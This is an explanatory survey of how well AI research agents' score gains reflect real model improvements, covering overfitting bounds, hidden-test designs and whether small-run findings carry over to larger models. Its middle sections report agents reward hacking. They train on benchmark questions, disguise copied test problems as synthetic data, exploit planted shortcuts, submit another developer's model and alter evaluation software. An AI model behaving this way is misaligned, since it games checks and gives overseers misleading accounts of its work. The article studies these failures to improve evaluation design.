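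Agents suit this experiment because a fresh agent has no memory of an earlier run. Bertran and colleagues gave Claude Opus three roles. An explorer made up to several hundred attempts at editing training code and training a model, and received each model's score on a validation set it could not see. Each time the explorer reached a new best score, a compressor read its records and described the method in at most 32 tokens. A reproducer then trained its own model from the description and the training data, without the explorer's code or scores.

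The eight tasks included predicting income from census records, generating images, predicting text and modelling human preferences. The explorer's validation scores stayed close to its scores on a separate held-out set in all eight. The reproducer matched the explorer at 38 of 41 checkpoints, each a new best score, and the three failures were on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In one language-modelling run, the explorer had made about 30 non-standard choices, but a 16-token description still preserved its performance, while an 8-token one did not.

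The figure of 38 out of 41 is less impressive than it looks, because a reproducer passed if its score was no more than 5% below the explorer's in relative terms. If the explorer reached 94% accuracy, a reproducer with 89.3% would pass despite making nearly twice as many errors. On the sentiment task, a reproducer could pass without learning anything from the description, since reproducers given an empty description averaged 91.1%, while the best model from a companion run reached about 94.3%.

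The gene-expression task is more convincing. Reproducers given an empty description averaged about 62%, compared with about 75% for the best model in the companion run. Those given a real description passed at all four checkpoints. Bertran and colleagues generated the data themselves, so Claude was also unlikely to know the answers from its training.

### A bound on what the agent could have learned

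In the companion runs, Bertran and colleagues replaced the explorer's scores with a single bit indicating whether the new model had beaten the best so far. On all eight tasks, explorers with one-bit feedback did as well as or slightly better on held-out data than explorers that received full scores. The differences between methods were apparently large enough that the explorer needed to know only which was better.

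One-bit feedback also makes it possible to prove a limit on overfitting. The explorer can react only to the string of yes and no answers it has received, so for a given training set and random seed, each possible string leads to one particular model. If there are few possible strings, there are few possible models, and it is unlikely that any of them has a badly misleading score. At the jth improvement, the limit is:

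ε_j = √( ln(2N_j / δ_j) ÷ 2n )

Here ε_j is the maximum gap between a model's validation accuracy and its true accuracy, n is the number of validation examples, N_j is the number of possible strings up to that improvement, and δ_j is the accepted probability that the limit fails. The formula is based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n independent results is likely to be from its expected value. It adjusts that limit to cover all N_j models at once.

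Suppose the explorer may make 50 queries and 7 improvements, with 5,000 validation examples and a 5% overall chance of failure. Splitting the 5% equally among the seven improvements gives δ_j = 0.05 ÷ 7, or about 0.0071.

- The first model always counts as an improvement, so N_1 = 1. Then ε_1 = √(ln 280 ÷ 10,000), which is about 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points.
- By the seventh improvement, the other six could have fallen anywhere among the remaining 49 queries. There are about 14 million ways to place them, so ε_7 = √(22.1 ÷ 10,000), which is about 0.047, or 4.7 points.

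The number of possible models has risen 14-million-fold, but the limit has only doubled because it depends on the logarithm of that number. If the replies gave exact scores, each of the 50 could take any of 5,001 values, and the same counting would give a limit of about 21 points. The limit for the 32-token descriptions is similar, about 20 points for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, so that experiment supports the explanation but doesn't provide a useful guarantee.

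A sharper formula for classification accuracy gave limits of 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification tasks, and the observed gaps between validation and held-out scores were at most 1.9 points. Limits of this size are tight enough to confirm large improvements but not small ones. By the simpler formula, reducing the limit at the seventh improvement to half a point would require about 440,000 validation examples, and the first- and fourth-placed ImageNet models were less than half a point apart. The experimenter must also fix the number of queries and improvements in advance, because choosing them after seeing the results would make the limit invalid.

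### When the agent controls the test

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They told the explorer that its "SOLE OBJECTIVE" was to maximize the validation score, and they gave it the validation examples with their answers. This time the validation score was more than 10% better in relative terms than the held-out score at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The agents had overfit by training directly on the validation data.

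These gains disappeared when a reproducer worked from a description of up to 128 tokens without the validation data. The reproducer fell more than 5% short of the explorer's validation score at all 38 overfitted checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64. A developer could check a suspicious result this way, although each check requires another training run.

The experiment doesn't show which change caused the overfitting. Some tasks also had much smaller validation sets (200 images instead of 5,000 for CIFAR-10) or deliberately wrong labels. Every exploit relied on direct access to the validation data, which suggests that hiding the data did more to protect the earlier results than any restraint by the agent. However, Bertran and colleagues did not report testing the aggressive instructions with the data still hidden.

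An agent can also go wrong just by choosing its own validation data. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) built a research agent at Meta and tested it on 30 past Kaggle competitions. In one version, the agents split the data and reported their own scores, as in some earlier systems. On average, their entries reached about the 57th percentile of the human leaderboard after 24 hours and did no better after 72. In the other version, where a separate program scored every attempt on the same hidden examples, entries reached about the 72nd percentile after 24 hours and the 76th after 72 hours.

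Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute this kind of stagnation to noise, meaning lucky splits of the data and faulty scoring code that sometimes gave perfect marks, rather than to overfitting, which earlier researchers had blamed. They chose the final entry in two ways, once with the data the agents had been optimizing against and once with data unused in the search. Both sets of results were almost the same and kept improving with time. If the agents had overfitted to the data they optimized against, choosing entries with it should have worked less well as the search went on. They warn that true overfitting may still appear when agents have more computing power.

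Both experiments support the view that capability resists Goodhart's law when an agent's designers keep the test fixed and hidden. They support it less strongly when test questions have leaked into a model's training data, because an agent built on that model has information about the test that no scoring rule can limit.

### Errors that both halves of a test share

Bertran and colleagues drew each validation set and its held-out set from the same distribution, usually by randomly splitting one pool of examples. Kaggle's public and private tests normally come from one pool too. Comparing scores on the two sets can detect overfitting to one of them, but not a fault in the pool, which affects both.

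In the preference task, a model learns to predict which of two answers a person preferred. Suppose the judges tended to choose the longer answer even when it was worse, a bias like the one agents exploited in *RSI Arena*. A model that learned to favour length would score almost the same on both halves, so comparing the scores would not reveal the problem.

Recht and colleagues came closest to testing beyond the original pool. Although they imitated it carefully, the best ImageNet model scored more than ten points lower on their new test. The ranking of models held up, which is encouraging for an agent that only needs to identify the better of two methods. But the new test used the same 1,000 categories and the same kind of photograph, so it could not show whether the better classifier was also better at anything else.

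## Do research agents improve the model or only its score?

In the experiments with hidden tests, research agents had few ways to inflate a score, because someone else held the answers and ran the evaluation. Other researchers have given agents more freedom, with a language model to train, internet access and, in some cases, the test itself. Only some of the resulting score gains came from improvements to the model.

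### Ten hours to train a language model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a base model, a target benchmark, one graphics processor and ten hours to post-train the model. A base model has only been pretrained, so it can continue a text but is unreliable at following instructions or answering in the format a test requires. The agent received no starter code or training data, but it could use any public dataset or method it found. The study paired each of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with each of seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations.

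| Model | Weighted average score |
|---|---|
| Base models in the standard test format | 7.5% |
| Base models with a few worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| The developers' own post-trained versions | 51.1% |

These results date from March 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about six months before, had scored 9.9%, so newer agents may well do better.

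The second row matters because base models often fail these tests through bad formatting. One scored 8.5% on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing would give 25%. A few worked examples fix much of this without any training. Rank and colleagues expect agents can reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. This training makes the model more useful, but it mostly brings out abilities the model already had.

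The best agent's average was 5.1 points higher than the second row's. Each benchmark's contribution to that lead is the difference on that benchmark multiplied by its weight in the average.

| Benchmark | Base model with examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.7% | 75.9% | +5.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 22.6% | 25.5% | +0.7 |
| Creative writing | 7.2% | 7.8% | +0.1 |
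| Competition mathematics | 5.1% | 5.0% | 0.0 |
| Health advice | 19.1% | 18.8% | −0.1 |
| School mathematics | 45.0% | 41.0% | −0.4 |
| Coding | 31.5% | 24.7% | −0.7 |

Training's lead over putting examples in the prompt comes entirely from function calling, in which a model writes an exact command for another program to carry out. On the other six benchmarks combined, ten hours of training did slightly worse than the examples. The coding figure partly reflects a penalty for cheating, since any run caught received the untrained model's score.

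The agents' best-known success also came in function calling. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on this benchmark, while Google's own post-trained version scored 67%. An agent also trained a Hugging Face model to 91%, compared with 84% for the developers' own version, which they had specifically trained to use tools. Rank and colleagues list a third win, 33% against 31% on GPQA. That difference could easily be luck, because with 448 questions each score has a standard error of about 2 points.

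The function-calling results suggest that an agent can build a working training pipeline and use it to teach a model one skill with little compute, whereas developers' own post-training can take thousands of processor hours. But Google's model also has to converse, reason and work in many languages, while the agent's model only had to pass one test. Rank and colleagues scored each model on its target alone, so the result doesn't show what else the agent's model could do or whether it had lost other abilities.

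Another reason for caution about the 89% is that the public copy of the function-calling data includes a portion labelled for training that contains the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice this, and trained on the test questions with three of the four base models. The 89% presumably comes from a run that passed the check for cheating, but it is far from typical, since the same agent averaged 30.8% on that benchmark once the penalties were included.

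### Training on the test

The agents could score their models on the target benchmark as often as they liked. The rules forbade them to train on the benchmark's questions, change the scoring script or submit a different model. After each run, another AI agent checked the code for violations.

In one round of audits, this judge raised 23 flags across five agents for contamination, meaning test questions, answers or close copies of them in the training data. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best average score, received 12 of the flags in 84 runs. Eight of those flags came from its 12 runs on the coding benchmark.

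The violations varied. Some agents trained directly on the test. Others mixed its questions into data they described as synthetic, and in one case Opus 4.6 copied problems and changed only the names. Some agents studied which questions their model had failed and wrote training examples to match. One used a public dataset that contained problems derived from the test, which a careful person might also have missed. Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model after its own training attempts had failed.

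All these violations make the score useless as evidence of skill, whether or not the agent meant to cheat. Intent matters more for prevention, because correcting a misleading label would remove one cause of violations but wouldn't stop an agent that disguises what it has copied.

Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding exploits, but their results for individual agents only weakly support this. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-best average, at 21.6%, and no flags for contamination. They acknowledge that the judge may have missed some violations or raised false alarms. Since the final score came from the same questions, the only defence was reading the agents' code.

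### Shortcuts planted in the data

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would take a shortcut that they were free to ignore. It used three prediction tasks built from artificial tables of numbers. An agent repeatedly edited its solution and received a score on a public test. *BAITBENCH* then scored the final version on a hidden test in which the shortcut no longer worked.

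The first task resembles predicting how much money customers will spend. The target is

y = β·x + b + noise

where x is a list of 50 measurements, β·x is the part of the target that they predict, and b is a personal offset that they do not reveal. The public test contains the same customers as the training data, so an agent can look up each customer's past spending and recover b. The hidden test contains only new customers, for whom there is nothing to look up.

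In the second task, each row of the public test has near-copies in the training data with the same answer. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so a score consistently above about 50% can come only from fitting the public answers. The agent could open the file containing those answers, although its instructions said to use them only through the scoring program.

Seven agents made 180 runs each. On average, two AI judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often logged no experiments, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. It also depended heavily on the task and was 82.5% with repeated customers, 72.5% with near-copies, and 16.3% with coin flips.

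The hidden test exposed the false gains. On the first two tasks, the prediction error of solutions judged to be hacks was typically 1.005 higher on hidden data than on public data. For the other solutions, the typical difference was 0.012. On the coin-flip task, accuracy typically fell by 25 points for hacks and by half a point for the rest. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so these differences don't independently confirm their verdicts, but the size of each solution's drop in performance doesn't depend on how it was judged.

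"Reward hacking" here covers any final solution that relied on the shortcut, even if the agent got there by ordinary optimization. Looking up a customer's history is sensible if the same customers will return, and in half the runs the agents had no warning that it would be a mistake. A separate check of the logs showed that most agents had noticed the shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly questioned the shortcut's validity in about a third of its hacking runs but submitted the solution anyway. DeepSeek V4 Pro usually presented the shortcut as a successful strategy.

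### Do warnings prevent it?

In the other half of the runs, the instructions warned against leaked data, duplicates and overlap between training and test data. Prasad and colleagues found that the warnings reduced the rate of reward hacking only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most, from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Asking agents to label each experiment as valid or invalid had no visible effect.

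METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had described similar behaviour on research tasks in *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* (2025). According to Prasad and colleagues, METR saw models alter the software that was evaluating them and found that instructions not to cheat helped only in narrow settings.

A participant in a one-week project organized by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, later repeated one of METR's observations by running OpenAI's o3 on a RE-Bench task about making model training more efficient. An AI judge found reward hacking in all ten runs. Clearer instructions didn't help, but a one-line threat of disqualification reduced it to three runs in ten. Ten runs of one model on one task are too few to show that threats work in general, and the participant considers the fix brittle.

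Even a warning that works fairly well may not protect an automated loop, because the loop keeps whichever attempt scores highest. Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts, and each has an independent 10% chance of using an exploit that outscores every honest attempt. The chance that the highest-scoring attempt uses an exploit is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A warning that halved the risk in each attempt would reduce this only to about 64%. Speed makes the problem worse by allowing more attempts. On RE-Bench, Wijk and colleagues found that agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as human experts.

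### Is validation loss a safer target than a benchmark?

Before building their own tasks, Prasad and colleagues ran a few agents on two existing projects. In one, Karpathy's loop, an agent tries to lower a small model's validation loss. They saw no cheating from Claude Code, Codex or agents based on three other models. They still saw no clear cheating after setting unattainable targets and telling agents that the results were essential for a funding demonstration.

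The other project was PostTrainBench, where none of four runs on the coding benchmark cheated under the original rules. When Prasad and colleagues removed the four rules that prohibited particular kinds of cheating, four of five runs cheated. One of those runs raised the score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 99.4% within a two-hour limit. An agent that didn't cheat had raised the same model's score to 53.0% in ten hours.

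Prasad and colleagues credit the better behaviour in Karpathy's loop to its clear instructions and orderly procedure, which requires agents to log every experiment and discard changes that don't help. In a small follow-up on school mathematics, adding one line about logging reduced cheating from two of three runs to none of three. But more than half of the runs on their later tasks ended in reward hacking, which counts against this explanation because they had closely adapted the instructions from Karpathy's, including the log and the rule for discarding changes.

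The target may therefore explain part of the difference. A benchmark has a limited set of questions and answers, which a model can memorize in a few hours. Validation loss is measured on much more text, and a small model trained for five minutes has little opportunity to memorize it. A training script also has many settings to adjust, so an agent can usually find another legitimate change to try.

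Agents may game the score because honest progress is often hard to make. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five recent papers, removed each one's new method and asked an agent running on GPT-5 to beat the older methods that remained. The agent succeeded in one of 15 runs. In PostTrainBench, Kimi K2.5 substituted a finished model only after its own training attempts had produced garbage.

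These comparisons involve few runs, and the projects differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the target. Any of the agents in Karpathy's loop could have falsified its score, so the loop's good record is evidence only about how those agents behaved.

### Keeping only changes that improve hidden scores

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that improves a research agent by rewriting the code around its language model, while leaving the model unchanged. This code controls how the agent searches, what it remembers and how it checks its work. AIDE² uses hidden scores to decide which changes to keep. Each round has four steps.

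1. An outer agent rewrites the code of the current research agent.
2. The new version works on a set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and agent design. It sees a public score for each attempt and has a fixed budget.
3. It chooses one solution for each task, which a program scores on private data.
4. The average of these private scores is the new version's grade. It replaces the current agent only if its grade is higher.

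Because the budget is fixed, an agent can't earn a better grade by spending more. In an eight-day run, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that human engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Of two repeat runs, one accepted two rewrites and the other accepted four.

The hidden data affected which rewrites survived. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the system rejected had beaten the current agent on the public score, so selecting by that score would have favored them. Some of those rejections may have been due to chance, because the grades are noisy too.

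The private score is hidden from the agent working on the tasks, but the outer agent reads it and tries to raise it, so it has become a target too. The best of 100 noisy scores is also likely to be somewhat too high. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four outside benchmarks that were not used in the selection.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
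| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (Kaggle competitions) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four, which is good evidence that the process found improvements that carry over beyond its own tasks. Its advantage over the human-built agent is less certain. It is clear on the programming contests, but on MLE-Bench and FML-bench the two agents are within about one standard error of each other. The weather result comes from three runs of one task, and the human-built agent's scores varied widely between runs. The version accepted at step 47 also did slightly better than the final one on MLE-Bench and the weather task, despite its lower grade.

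Srikanth and colleagues work at Weco AI, which sells research agents and developed the human-built agent in the comparison. They also chose the tasks, the baseline and the outside tests, so an independent replication would be a valuable check.

Srikanth and colleagues also checked whether the rewritten agents had become better at exploiting scores. Each agent tried to speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a graphics processor, and saw how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then used the kernel to train a real neural network. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it ran more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed in training or kept less than half of its speed-up there.

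The failure rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-built agent, although nothing in the grade had rewarded this. Across 38 combinations of kernel and network, those rates are about 21, 12 and 15 failures, so the final agent beat the human-built one by only three cases. The measure also can't distinguish deliberate exploitation from a legitimate optimization that doesn't carry over. An agent that rarely sped anything up would have a low rate too, so the fall doesn't by itself show that training got faster.

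One of the accepted changes, included in the final agent, works around a fault in the hidden scoring script for one task. The fault made the whole evaluation crash if a single test case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired a broken evaluation when it might have exploited it. But the patch also shows that a rewrite could affect how the hidden scoring ran, so the agent was not fully separated from its final test. Part of the higher grade may come from fewer crashes rather than better research.

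Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether the improved agent was better at improving agents. They used the version from step 47 as the outer agent in three runs of 50 steps, and the human-built agent in three others. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. The improved agent got close to its final grade sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs each are too few to show whether it is the better outer agent. The agent became better at research tasks, but the experiment provides no evidence that its progress would speed up.

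### A secure evaluator with the wrong metric

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a twelve-week project at Amazon that applied Karpathy's method to two parts of a book recommendation service, with more than 220 experiments. In both parts, the agent could read its scores but couldn't change the program that produced them, so it couldn't tamper with the evaluation. However, one of the metrics turned out to be easy to satisfy without achieving anything useful.

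That metric belonged to a system that sorts millions of books into clusters, then into smaller clusters within them. It was called weighted coherence:

weighted coherence = 0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

L1, L2 and L3 are the average similarities between books in the same cluster at the first, second and third levels. The agent found it could raise the score just by allowing many more clusters. Splitting 100 assorted books into 50 pairs of near-identical ones raises the average similarity, but nobody can browse the result. At the deeper levels, many clusters ended up with a single book.

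Chandran and colleagues call this metric fixation, meaning that the agent pursues the metric it has without checking whether it is the right one. They limited the number of levels and added measures of genre and cluster size. The best coherence score rose to 0.735, compared with 0.348 for a version tuned by hand. But in 15 runs and over 150 experiments, no configuration met the targets for coherence, genre and cluster size at once. They concluded that the targets conflicted, and the human researchers handled this in a separate step after the model.

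The other system's only metric was how often a customer's next purchase appeared among the six books closest to one they had already bought. It rose from 3.79% to 6.90% on the best of 11 evaluation dates, or to 6.18% averaged over all 11. Chandran and colleagues say that metric fixation could not occur here because there was only one target. But having only one metric seems to make fixation undetectable rather than impossible, since they noticed it in the first system through other measures.

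The agent sometimes looked beyond its score. During an unrelated experiment, it noticed that about 83% of the catalogue was missing from the recommendations and, without being asked, added a way to include those books, though the change didn't raise its score. It could notice this because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data.

Chandran and colleagues hadn't yet checked either metric against what customers did, though customer trials were under way. Their remedies for metric fixation were to report several measures, explain to the agent what each was for, and have people inspect the results between runs. They consider the problem only partly solved.

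### Who holds the final test

| Experiment | What the agent could reach | How the final test was used |
|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench | The benchmark and its questions | To score the finished model |
| BAITBENCH | The public test and its answers | A hidden test exposed false gains afterwards |
| AIDE² | Public scores, and in one case the behaviour of a hidden scoring script | Hidden scores decided which rewrites survived |
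| Amazon's clustering | Scores, but not the scoring program | The same metric decided what to keep |

The false gains were most serious where an agent could access the answers or a close substitute for them. The best results came from AIDE², which used private data to decide which changes to keep and a further set of benchmarks to check the outcome. The rates can't be compared directly because the agents, tasks and definitions of cheating all differ. Still, a comparison within one system supports the same conclusion, since a quarter of the rejected rewrites had won on the public score.

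Withholding the answers from the agent works better than forbidding it to use them. PostTrainBench could have kept its visible benchmarks for development and scored the finished models on new questions of the same kind. An agent could then train on every visible question without directly raising its final score. This would also have caught most of the contamination without requiring a judge to decide what the agent intended.

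A hidden test corrects the research only if its result determines what happens next. In BAITBENCH, the hidden scores revealed the agents' shortcuts only after the agents had finished, so the agents kept building on those shortcuts until the end. AIDE² dropped a rewrite as soon as the rewrite's hidden grade fell short, but each use of the grade also gave the outer agent something to optimize. A developer who uses hidden grades to select rewrites needs another test that the loop has never used, and has to replace that test once its results start to guide the research.

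Someone had to look at Amazon's clusters because hidden data would not have helped. Splitting books into ever smaller groups would have raised coherence on hidden books too.

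## Do gains found in small experiments survive in large models?

A hidden test can show that an agent's gain is real for the model it trained. But the developer usually wants the gain in a much larger model, which the agent never trains because it needs many trials that each take little compute. In FML-bench, for example, Zou and colleagues limited each validation run to 40 minutes on one graphics processor so that an agent could finish its 100 steps in a few days.

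A short run on a small model is therefore also a proxy, and it can mislead even when no one cheats. An agent may measure the small model correctly and still draw a false conclusion about the large one.

### Why a change may help only the small model

The best value of a setting often depends on the model's size. Karpathy's loop grew out of nanochat, his project for training small chat models cheaply, in which the number of layers determines the model's size and most of its other settings. On a 12-layer model, he had found that the best batch size, the amount of text processed between updates to the model's parameters, was half a million tokens. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, his log of record training runs, a 26-layer model did better with a million. Doubling the batch let him shorten the training slightly, and the time fell from 2.91 to 2.76 hours.

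Short runs also favour changes that produce quick early progress. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, asked how anyone could know that a change chosen in five-minute runs didn't harm the eventual result. An invented example shows the danger. Suppose the loss after t minutes of training follows

loss = floor + a ÷ √t

where the floor is the level that the loss approaches in a very long run. The current recipe has a floor of 0.80 and a = 0.50, and an agent proposes a change that gives a floor of 0.85 and a = 0.35. After five minutes the current recipe has reached 1.024 and the changed one 1.007, so the agent keeps the change. The curves cross at nine minutes. After an hour the current recipe would have reached 0.865, against 0.895 for its replacement.

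Another cause is regularization, a family of techniques that make it harder for a model to memorize its training data. Removing these techniques may improve a small model that has trouble fitting the data at all, but a larger model can memorize more and may need them.

A fixed time limit also makes results depend on hardware. Karpathy's autoresearch looks for the best model that a particular machine can train in five minutes, so a change that speeds up each step allows more training steps, in addition to any other effect it has. That advantage may disappear on another machine or in a model with a different bottleneck.

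### Karpathy's 20 changes

The best-known evidence that gains carry over comes from Karpathy's use of his loop in March 2026. VentureBeat reported that in one overnight run, the agent completed 126 experiments and lowered validation loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte. Karpathy then left an agent to work on a 12-layer model for two days. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), an article in Fortune, reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped.

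Karpathy tested the changes on a larger model, which had 24 layers that were also wider. He measured the "time to GPT-2", the hours eight H100 processors need to train a model that beats OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on the CORE suite of 22 evaluations. The changes cut this time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%. He wrote in nanochat's *Leaderboard* that they "easily translated" to the larger model.

CORE scores are noisy, so it matters that he repeated the runs. Seven identical runs of the previous record had averaged 0.2571, with scores from 0.2512 to 0.2677, and three fell short of GPT-2's 0.2565. Five runs with the agent's changes averaged 0.2690 despite the shorter training. If they varied about as much as the earlier seven, the difference is roughly four standard errors and unlikely to be due to luck.

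Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that a second round brought the time down to 1.65 hours. For that round, he had told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a public project where people compete to train a small language model quickly. Most of what the agent tried was tuning, but some of the changes that helped were new pieces of architecture.

These results show that an agent's discoveries can survive a doubling of depth and a much longer run. But the larger model is still tiny, and Karpathy compares talking to it with talking to a kindergartener. The leaderboard also reports only the combined effect of the 20 changes, not how much each contributed at 24 layers or how many would be useful in a model a thousand times larger. Another commenter in the same discussion asked whether the improvements were broadly useful or "industrialized overfitting" to one combination of model, dataset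 and hardware. The 24-layer test partly answers that question, because it used a different model but the same dataset.

People who compete in such races also doubt that every human discovery will carry over to larger models. The nanoGPT speedrun asks contestants to reach a fixed validation loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. METR (2026) describes it as a small-scale version of language-model pretraining. It counted four recent contributions credited to AI agents by April 2026. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a summary of the changes that cut the record from 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds, warns that "Not everything will generalize to larger scales".

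### From ten minutes of training to an hour

In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested whether findings from short training runs hold in longer ones. They adapted Karpathy's set-up so that agents could pursue nine different targets, such as fewer parameters, less memory or a shorter training time. A candidate counted only if its validation loss stayed below 1.05 bits per byte. Each search allowed 100 experiments, each with ten minutes of training. They collected the 32 distinct findings from these searches into a library.

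They then gave the library to an agent and asked it to build the best model it could with an hour of training. The agent could select, combine and modify the earlier ideas. Its final program reached 0.9112 bits per byte on held-out data, compared with 0.9295 for the reference program. With equal computation, its training loss was 2.8% lower. The gain survived a change in the length of training, but both models had 50.33 million parameters, so this experiment didn't test whether it would hold in a larger model.

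Part of the gain may come from the new search, since the agent chose and adjusted ideas using one-hour results and the reference program was not developed through such a search. The experiment supports the claim that short runs can lead to useful ideas, but it is weaker evidence that a short run can be used to predict which program will be better after an hour.

In a stricter test, the same researchers took six winning programs from the ten-minute searches and trained them unchanged for an hour. Two programs came from each of the three targets, which were training time, training data and number of updates. All six did worse than the reference, scoring between 0.9365 and 0.9765 bits per byte.

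Several programs had been well ahead for much of the hour. One reached 0.9593 after 30 minutes on about 1.0 billion tokens, whereas the reference needed about 1.8 billion tokens to reach that value. It led until about minute 51, and probably lost the lead because of its learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the parameters. Training recipes usually lower this rate towards the end, but the program had reached its minimum by about minute 27 and could learn little after that. Another program's rate had fallen to zero by minute 24.

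An automated loop that promotes its winners unchanged would have discarded a better program in favor of any of these six. The agents had selected the six for reaching 1.05 quickly, not for their quality after an hour, and Chen, Ge and colleagues deliberately left them unchanged. The failure looks easy to repair, since a person who wanted to train longer would normally stretch the learning-rate schedule to match.

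### Speed-ups that leave the model alone

Some improvements are less likely to depend on scale. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent that rewrites programs and keeps the versions that score best. The agent wrote a rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into blocks that suit Google's processors. The multiplications ran 23% faster on average than with the rule engineers had written. Google adopted the new rule, which cut the training time of Gemini, its main family of language models, by 1%.

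Dividing the multiplication into blocks differently leaves its result essentially the same, so the model learns what it would have learned anyway. The agent could also time the operations at the sizes that Gemini uses, without training Gemini. The range of possible failures is narrower. In the AIDE² experiment, for example, some kernels ran faster in isolation but crashed or lost their advantage during training. The gain fell from 23% to 1% mostly because the faster operations took up only a small share of the total time.

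Making each training step faster is probably the safest kind of gain for an agent to pursue. The agent can measure the speedup within hours of starting a training run, but it may need weeks to find out whether the model learns more from each step.

### Choices that reversed

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent work on an image classifier with an unusual design for about ten weeks. The agent ran roughly 100 experiments, changing one thing at a time and keeping a change only if accuracy improved. Partway through, the researchers switched from a model with 5.8 million parameters to one with 22 million, and from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of 10.

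Three regularization choices the agent made using the small model turned out to be wrong for the larger one. They concerned mixup, which trains a model on blends of two pictures; label smoothing, which discourages complete confidence in any one answer; and drop-path, which randomly skips some of the network's layers during training.

| Technique | Effect on accuracy with 5.8 million parameters | Effect on accuracy with 22 million parameters |
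|---|---|---|
| Mixup | Removing it gained 0.68 points | Adding it gained 0.77 points |
| Label smoothing | Removing it gained 0.13 points | Adding it gained 0.30 points |
| Drop-path | Removing it gained 0.46 points | Removing it lost 0.60 points |

The agent carried its old settings into the new phase and didn't flag that they might no longer apply. It retested them after the researchers told it to re-tune the training recipe, and the correction then took only a few experiments. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest that an agent should record the model and dataset on which it validated each finding, and repeat the most important tests when either changes.

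The case is less clear as evidence about size. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training pictures per category as CIFAR-10, which could by itself make regularization more useful, and the experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of size. The differences for label smoothing are also small enough to be chance, given 10,000 test pictures. The agent never checked this by repeating runs with different random seeds, although its instructions had listed that as a possible direction. The case does show fairly well that an agent may treat a local result as a general one until somebody intervenes.

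Wen, Hall, Ma and Liang (2025) isolated the effect of model size better in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Researchers had claimed that many optimizers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. Wen and colleagues compared ten optimizers on models with 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters, carefully tuning each one, including AdamW. The best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models, saving about 29% of training time, but only about 1.1 times as fast on the largest, saving about 9%.

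Some of the original claims were too high even for small models, because they came from comparing a well-tuned new optimizer with a poorly tuned AdamW. A research agent could easily make the same mistake, since nearly any change that happens to compensate for a poorly tuned starting recipe will look like a discovery. Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two optimizers could reverse late in training as the learning rate decayed, much as the programs from the ten-minute searches fell behind.

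The new optimizers still helped at 1.2 billion parameters, but a developer who adopted one based on small experiments would have gained only about a third as much as expected. Overestimating a real gain may be the more common way for small experiments to mislead. A company could use such a method for years without noticing the shortfall, because the model would never get worse.

### Is validation loss the robust target?

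If small runs mislead mainly about size and duration, a developer might hope that validation loss in the full-size model is the target that resists gaming. Loss has some good properties for this purpose. It depends on the probability that a model gives to each token that actually comes next:

loss in bits = average of −log₂(probability given to the correct token)

Assigning a probability of 1/2 to the correct next token adds one bit to the loss, and assigning it 1/1,000 adds about ten, so a model cannot improve its score by guessing confidently. To fake a low loss, an agent would have to gain access to the validation text or the scoring code. In *Auto-Research Arena*, the evaluator directly measures each candidate's loss and resource use. Karpathy's loop lacks this protection.

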